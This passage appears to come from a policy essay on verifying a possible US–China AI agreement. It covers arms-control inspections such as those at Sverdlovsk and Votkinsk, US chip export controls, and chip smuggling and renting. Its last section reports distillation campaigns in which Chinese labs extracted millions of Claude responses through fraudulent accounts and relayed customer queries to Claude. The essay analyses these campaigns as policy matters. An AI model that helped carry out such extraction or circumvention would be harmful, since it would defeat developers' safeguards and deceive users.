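In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts reviewed their intelligence from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. The signs suggested an accident but did not prove one.

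Outside scientists could not investigate in the city until 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relied on a list of the dead, autopsy notes, gravestones and interviews with families. The researchers mapped where 66 of the patients, including some survivors, had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

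Five men who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it that began on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but rarely again that month. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The team concluded that a cloud of anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April. The spores may have weighed less than a gram in total. According to UTMB, a medical school in Texas, a maintenance worker had removed an air filter and nobody had replaced it.

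Some of the same scientists had heard Soviet doctors defend the meat explanation in 1988 and found it plausible. It took 15 years to publish good evidence of the anthrax's source, even though the leak had killed dozens of people. A violation that harmed nobody would have been much harder to prove.

### The admission and the failed protocol

In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. That September Russia promised to let American and British experts into its biological weapons facilities, but it never opened the military laboratories. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia withdrew the admission and now says that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

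Members of the convention began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 in a speech by its negotiator, Donald Mahley, published as USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Mahley compared biological weapons with chemical weapons, which are subject to regular inspections under a 1990s treaty. Only a limited number of plants make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment. But almost any sizeable biology laboratory could work on weapons, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would have visited a small sample, mostly in countries that nobody suspected, and might have learned trade secrets or details of American defences against germ attacks.

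Mahley added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give accurate or complete information. Supporters of the draft thought this standard was too high. Brazil's delegate replied that no treaty could be "absolutely fool-proof", according to the Acronym Institute. The Clinton administration had also doubted that anyone could fully verify the ban, but it thought that more openness would help deter violations.

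Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted inspections of suspected violations to require approval from the Security Council, where it has a veto. It later proposed excluding evidence from defectors, and it opposed any investigation of suspicious disease outbreaks. Iran and others wanted to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment. But Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that over 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had accepted the chairman's draft as the basis for a final decision. Ward could still be right, because the talks required consensus and a few countries could have blocked the result.

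Inspections might well have exposed a programme as large as the Soviet one, but probably not a small one. They could not have ruled out weapons work in every laboratory, but Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and had standby factories for mass production, which are harder to explain away than a few flasks. A right to investigate outbreaks would have helped most, since inspectors in Sverdlovsk in May 1979 could have drawn Meselson's map within weeks. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused such a right in 1972, and Russia still opposed it in the 1990s.

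### Six years of talks about missiles

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. The United States had no equivalent there. In 1979 its NATO allies agreed to accept 572 American missiles from late 1983 and to simultaneously seek a treaty. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) describes what followed.

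| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | President Reagan offers to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scraps its own |
| November 1983 | Soviet negotiators walk out |
| March 1985 | Talks resume |
| October 1986 | The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepts intrusive inspections in principle |
| July 1987 | Gorbachev agrees to eliminate all missiles in the class |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty |

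The formal talks took about six years, including a 16-month break. The Soviet Union had resisted intrusive inspections since the Baruch Plan of 1946, but once Gorbachev accepted them, the two governments finished the treaty in only 14 months.

This case gives accelerationists some support. The Soviet Union rejected Reagan's offer when the American missiles were only planned, and accepted a broader version after they had arrived in Europe. But Gorbachev came to power in the meantime, so the missiles cannot fully explain the change. The United States also offered throughout to give up the missiles, which is very different from building weapons and refusing to discuss limits.

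### How the inspections worked

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, with technical details, and updated it every six months. Inspectors checked the list in several ways.

| Type of inspection | What the inspectors did |
|---|---|
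| Baseline | Checked the first list against what they found at each site |
| Elimination | Watched the other country destroy its missiles and launchers |
| Close-out | Confirmed that a site had stopped all work on banned missiles |
| Short-notice | Returned to sites that were or had been on the list |
| Continuous | Watched the gates of one factory day and night |

In July and August 1988, American teams carried out 114 baseline inspections and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By May 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

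The hardest problem was the factory at Votkinsk, in a closed city near the Urals. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar-looking first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25's was 3.07 metres.

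The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the solution. Up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and could patrol the factory's perimeter but not enter it. They weighed and measured every wagon big enough to hold a banned missile, and used a scanner to find the length and diameter of the missile in its canister. Eight times a year, they could choose a canister and have it opened. Anyone trying to smuggle out an SS-20 could not know which canister they would choose. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

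### A new missile and the end of the treaty

The right to inspect lasted 13 years and ended in 2001. Russia reportedly began secret work on a new cruise missile, the 9M729, a few years later and started flight tests in 2008, according to CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)*.

The treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it did not intend to base the missile there. Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had exploited this (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together, the tests let it develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia repeatedly denied any violation.

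If inspections had lasted longer, Russia would have had more to hide, but inspectors still might not have caught this. They could visit only sites that were or had been on the list, and Russia could have built a new missile at a factory that was never listed.

The United States was also slow to respond. It raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that the first meeting made no progress. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that such delay is typical because Washington avoids accusing others of violations to protect the arms control process. If an AI agreement broke down, six years of complaints would far outlast the American lead.

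President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), he cited the Russian missile and China, which the treaty did not bind. Neither Washington nor Moscow made a serious effort to save the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019). The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019.

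### Openness and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a theory of why one treaty had inspectors and so many others never came about. A government needs to see enough of its rival's activity to know that the rival is keeping an agreement. But this monitoring may also reveal the rival's military weaknesses, and if the government learned too much, it might prefer to attack or build more weapons.

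Their model sets a minimum for openness. Suppose a government is tempted to build a banned weapon in secret. Let λ be the chance that it succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that its rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit it would lose if the agreement collapsed, G the gain from having the weapon and k the cost of trying. If we leave out the discounting of future benefits, the government keeps its word when

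[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss, because the agreement ends if the rival detects the attempt or if the weapon appears. If S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, values chosen only for illustration, an attempt with a 10% chance of success requires the rival to have at least a 44% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 15%, the rival needs at least a 76% chance. So weapons that a country can build quickly require much closer monitoring.

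An arms agreement is possible only if countries can reveal enough to verify compliance without endangering their security. They have to reveal more when the items being limited are small or look civilian, and they can safely reveal less when other secrets are kept in the same place. A treaty needs no inspectors if countries can already see enough through their own intelligence, such as spies or satellites. This was true of the battleships that the great powers limited in the 1920s, before satellites existed.

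Iraq had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A Chinese or American refusal to admit AI inspectors would be similarly hard to interpret.

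Coe and Vaynman use the missile treaty as one of their main cases. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The later plan for Votkinsk revealed much less. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The missiles were as easy to hide in 1987 as in 1983, so the treaty became possible because inspection methods improved and Soviet leaders changed their minds. This is also a weakness in the theory, because if leaders can revise their view of the danger so quickly, it is hard to say in advance which agreements are impossible.

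The theory also explains why the Biological Weapons Convention failed. Verifying compliance would have meant opening military laboratories and drug companies to inspectors, and even that might not have been enough. Governments could agree on the convention in 1972 only because it did not require inspections.

AI shares features with both cases. Like biology, it has both civilian and military uses, and a finished model is even easier to hide than a germ culture. But training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could count much as they counted missiles. The data centres with those chips also hold companies' most valuable secrets, so inspectors would need something like the scanner at Votkinsk, which could identify a banned missile without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

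## Limits on chip sales to China

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit how many advanced chips China can get, as no treaty lets inspectors count AI chips. The controls have helped hold Chinese companies to a small share of the world's computing power, but many chips have got past them, and Chinese models are much closer in capability to American ones than the shortage of chips would suggest.

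### Why chips are the point of control

Governments can control AI chips more easily than ideas or software because chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American data centres, according to Stanford HAI. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits.

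Frontier training also needs chips in bulk, so small-scale smuggling would not get a laboratory very far. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of processors used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites experts who think training a frontier model could take millions by 2030.

China has most of what it needs to compete in AI besides chips. In 2024 it added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States did, and it trains far more scientists and engineers. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) therefore called chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up.

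### Four years of changing rules

The first controls limited the performance of chips that American companies could sell to China, and Nvidia designed chips that fell just under the limits. Its H800 could calculate as fast as its best chip, the H100, but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. After Washington banned the H800 in October 2023, Nvidia offered the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's processing power.

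The policy has since changed direction several times. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describe most of the steps below.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
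| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of the H20 |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power |
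| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad |

Days before Trump agreed to allow H200 sales to China, Chhabra had asked the administration not to. But in July 2026, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had told Congress that exports so far were "minimal". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

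Beijing was also holding the chips back. It approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August, case by case. Each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

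### Smuggled chips

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said Nvidia itself had obeyed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

In March, American prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending servers and other AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet citing an NBC report. If a server with eight AI chips costs $400,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips.

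Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China are rough. In *No Red Flags*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million chips.

Part of their evidence comes from customs records. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's as an export to China. China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan reports with China. Some of this is legal trade in ordinary servers, but the machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000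 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026, which would buy about 220,000 chips at $400,000 for eight. So the public records point to a large smuggling trade, but they don't support the full estimate, which relies on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them in another country. Until November, the rules placed few restrictions on this. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, cited reports of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

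The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after a call from Nvidia's top lawyer. These reports came out in November, along with reports of Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Huang then resigned at the board's request but returned within weeks. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on a trade blacklist.

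A week earlier, the department had issued its new rule on renting. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model.

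The limit treats linked data centres as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power at many unconnected sites. That would suit running a finished model better than training a new one, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, presumably because no chip leaves the country.

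### A law on locating chips

The Chip Security Act, proposed in Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for checking whether anyone has diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to check: inspections of data centres, statements by the companies that own the chips, and signals from the chips.

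The time a chip takes to respond to a signal from a known server limits how far away the chip can be. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that does not respond might be in China or just switched off.

The chip industry's trade association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

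*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, finds two weaknesses in a March draft of the act. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. It could also settle for "periodic" inspections, and a company that knew when inspectors were coming could move incriminating items beforehand. The 1987 missile treaty allowed short-notice inspections, which make hiding evidence harder.

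On 8 December the House added the bill to its annual defence bill, along with two others restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Congress was expected to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

### How much compute China has

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Five American companies owned 71%, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

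Other counts put China's share higher. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data and gets about 11% by measuring the electricity that the chips use. That figure is probably higher because Chinese chips do less work per watt. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts China at 15% and the United States at 75%.

Epoch AI's 5% estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Stanford HAI puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so Chinese companies' 5% share would have been about 900,000. If SemiAnalysis is right about smuggling, and the smuggled chips are about as good as H100s, counting them would roughly double the Chinese total. The comparison is rough because the smuggling estimate was made almost a year later.

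China makes relatively few AI chips. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 that year. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have supplied less than 2% of the AI computing power added worldwide in 2025. Kessler was defending the controls and had a reason to give a low figure, but Chinese production would still be small if it were several times his figure.

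China's chips are also lower in quality. Feith says in *AI American Dream* that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's latest chip still lags behind Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

The main bottleneck is manufacturing equipment. ASML cannot legally sell EUV machines to China, so Chinese factories have to print fine circuits in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The United States also restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Chhabra considers equipment controls more durable than controls on finished chips, because a country can smuggle or stockpile chips, but replacing a whole set of machines is very hard.

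### From a compute ratio to months

Rhodium Group estimates that the United States has about six times as much compute as Chinese companies can use, including what they rent or smuggle. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If American compute grew at the same rate, the United States had a sixth of its present compute t years ago, where

3.3^t = 6, so t = ln 6 / ln 3.3 ≈ 1.5 years

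China's compute is therefore about 18 months behind. Chinese models would also be 18 months behind if companies in both countries used the same share of their chips for frontier work, used them equally well and learned nothing from one another. If compute growth slowed to a doubling each year, the same sixfold gap would equal 31 months.

The measured lag in released models is only four to eight months, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Chinese companies clearly do learn from American ones. They may also concentrate their chips better. As Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains, the top laboratories use only part of the world's AI compute, so a country with a sixth of the chips could give its best laboratory more than a sixth of what an American competitor has.

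Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to widen the compute gap to twelvefold in 2027. By the same formula, that adds seven months to the lag in compute. If the lag in models stayed the same fraction of the lag in compute, it would grow by only one and a half to three months. That fits the autumn forecast of a lag of up to nine months. The longer lag would give American companies a little more time for safety work, but far less than Amodei wants.

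### What DeepSeek and Kimi show

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1. The release prompted the argument, described in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, that if a Chinese company could match the leading models with so little compute, huge numbers of the best chips might be unnecessary and the controls pointless.

DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, American chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. R1 therefore shows that clever engineering can save a great deal of compute, and that the first version of the controls was weak. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues that compute still matters because the country with more of it can run more experiments and serve more users. An American company can also use DeepSeek's published methods on many more chips.

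The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it obtained through distillation. The White House has an interest in this account, since it makes K3 look less like a Chinese achievement. If the account is true, the controls failed to keep the chips from Moonshot, but China had not replaced American chips with its own. McGuire concludes in a Council on Foreign Relations interview that China is becoming more reliant on American technology.

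Neither model shows how good Chinese AI would be without the controls. Chhabra says this is the question that matters, but nobody can observe the answer. China's share of compute has fallen while its models have stayed about as far behind, so spillover may be making up for the missing chips. The effect of the controls may also be delayed, because laboratories can use old chips for years.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

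Supporters think limits on chip sales make caution possible, which is why Anthropic wants them alongside pacing. McGuire says Washington probably cannot stop distillation completely, but that distillation replaces only part of the training process and the rest still needs compute.

Huang argues that tighter controls push China to build its own chips, whereas sales would keep it dependent on American ones. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* points out that foreign competitors can take the business American companies give up, and that officials cannot track chips at scale. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* says critics complain that nobody has clearly defined or measured the controls' security benefits.

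Rhodium Group's forecasts for 2030 show how much depends on Huang's claim. They express American compute as a multiple of the compute Chinese companies could use.

| American policy | If Chinese chip production stays weak | If it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strictly enforces controls on chips and renting | 17 times | 5 times |

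For any given level of Chinese production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But if Huang is right that strict controls turn weak Chinese production into strong production, the United States would have the same fivefold lead in 2030 with or without them.

The evidence is mostly against an effect that large. China began its push for an independent chip industry in 2014, eight years before the 2022 controls, with a state-backed fund of $26.1 billion, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*. And when Trump offered the H200, Beijing rationed it, which shows that it had already decided not to depend on better foreign chips. Huang could reply that Beijing made this decision because of the controls, and they probably did make Chinese companies more willing to buy from Huawei. But if so, selling more chips now would not reverse that effect.

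Chinese analysts accept part of both arguments. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, they say that tighter controls could limit access to advanced computing power, and that demand for cheap AI services could speed up the move to Chinese chips.

Renting out chips may be a better compromise than selling them. An American cloud company could see roughly how much compute a Chinese customer was using and cut it off in a crisis, which is impossible once a chip is in China. But before being cut off, the customer could train a model and keep the weights.

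### Controls and the chances of an agreement

Critics also warn that the controls make Beijing less willing to accept limits on AI. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of critical raw materials. But Trump and Xi still discussed guardrails when they met in Shenzhen, only days after the November rule on renting. This is modest evidence against the critics' warning, because the two leaders agreed to little that would require either country to give anything up.

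The United States might also offer chips in return for inspections, which would give Beijing a reason it otherwise lacks to accept limits. That offer will lose value as China makes more of its own chips. Counts of China's chips already miss smuggled ones, and counting will get harder as domestic production grows. American officials can learn from Nvidia and its suppliers how many chips they have made, but they would have to estimate Huawei's output from outside, as the CIA did with Soviet uranium.

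On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable.

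These rules would deny the United States very little at first, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. They would matter more if Chinese companies took the lead or stopped publishing their weights. They may also give Beijing more information about what its own companies are building. Until Beijing issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

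## Copying, theft and the security of American models

Chinese laboratories can make up for scarce chips by doing their own research, reading what others publish, hiring people with American experience, training their models on the answers of American models, or stealing. American companies can do something about the last two, but little about the rest. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore separates the abilities China develops itself from those it gets from the United States. A country deciding whether to slow down needs to know how far its rival would get without drawing on its work.

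### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, owed much to the company's own research. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model tried each problem several times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that problem. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported that this method alone, with no worked examples to imitate, raised the model's score on an American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. Academic groups soon reproduced the effect on small models.

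Published methods helped too. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a design close to that of DeepSeek's V3, which DeepSeek had described in detail. Moonshot trained it with an improved version of Muon, a training method that the American researcher Keller Jordan had put online.

Hiring probably explains less. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, but most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for living costs. It also notes that many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute. A lab with few chips can then replicate them.

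*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated the position of Kimi K3, which appeared in July 2026, on Epoch AI's index and put its calendar lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. An analyst at the American Enterprise Institute was therefore too generous in saying that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", as reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Based on the trends of Moonshot and Zhipu, a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 8.7 months after that model's April release (range 6.6 to 12.5 months).

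China caught up faster in hacking, at least. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about six and a half months after Mythos Preview, and it matched the later Mythos 5 in the British tests.

### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns to match the whole list of probabilities that a "teacher" produces. If the teacher gives word w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training reduces

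−Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

This sum is lowest when the two lists match. If the teacher puts 70% on one word and 30% on another, a student that gives each 50% scores 0.69, and one that matches the teacher scores 0.61.

Customers of Claude or GPT mostly see only the finished text, so distillers today usually have to work from the answers alone, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. They usually can't see the most valuable text, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which shows the student model how to reach a solution.

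A small collection of one model's answers can be useful for training another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a university team that took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The team turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which it used to improve one of Alibaba's models. But the model being trained must already be capable, and training and running it still take compute.

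American companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. They object when competitors distil those models without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms of use.

### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named more companies and gave much larger figures.

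| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

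Anthropic says some of these exchanges were requests from Moonshot's own customers, which Moonshot secretly passed to Claude almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period, presenting the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot kept at least some of those exchanges for training. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance footage and did not know that an American company was receiving it. Zhipu used Claude largely to tidy up reasoning it had already collected.

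In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that named six companies and called distillation "the critical core" of their AI development. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

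China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's "self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). At a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no firm commitments. A memo from Fudan University (2026) argues that Washington wants to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests.

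The Chinese are right that distillation itself is legal and common, but that does not excuse the fake identities and stolen credit cards that Anthropic says the networks supplying these companies used. American developers also build on Chinese models, as Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, but they mostly use models whose makers chose to publish them.

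### How much distillation explains

The agencies' advisory is weak evidence for its boldest claim, that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. The models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek may have used some of these models for later versions, but it could not have used them to train the original R1.

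The advisory also says Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, by scaling01's count. Moonshot must have done most of the work on such a large model before Fable's release, so Fable's answers could have improved only the last stages of training.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models to build K3, according to *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026). In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations. Anthropic's detailed figures, which came two months later, weaken the objection about evidence. *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* (Li, 2026) reports that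 some Chinese developers also doubt the official account of K3 as a homegrown success.

The best evidence that distillation works comes from Anthropic, which trained models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on a programming benchmark. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. The gap of almost nine points shows the benefit of access to the full reasoning, but without the model's score before training, we can't tell how much distillation adds in total.

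Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence that a Chinese lab can match an American model's hacking ability without copying that model. It matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on hacking within months, although Mythos 5 is not open to the public and Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil it. Moonshot may still have learned from Anthropic's public models.

People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap with American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distilled data is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but is far from the main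 driver of Chinese progress.

Their view fits the evidence better. Chinese companies have distilled American models on a huge scale, and this has almost certainly saved them time and money, especially in programming and reasoning. But a company that could only copy would not have produced R1's training method or K3.1 Pro. No public evidence supports a precise figure for how much of their progress came from copying, or the 81% of initial progress that Gan's main example attributes to spillover of all kinds.

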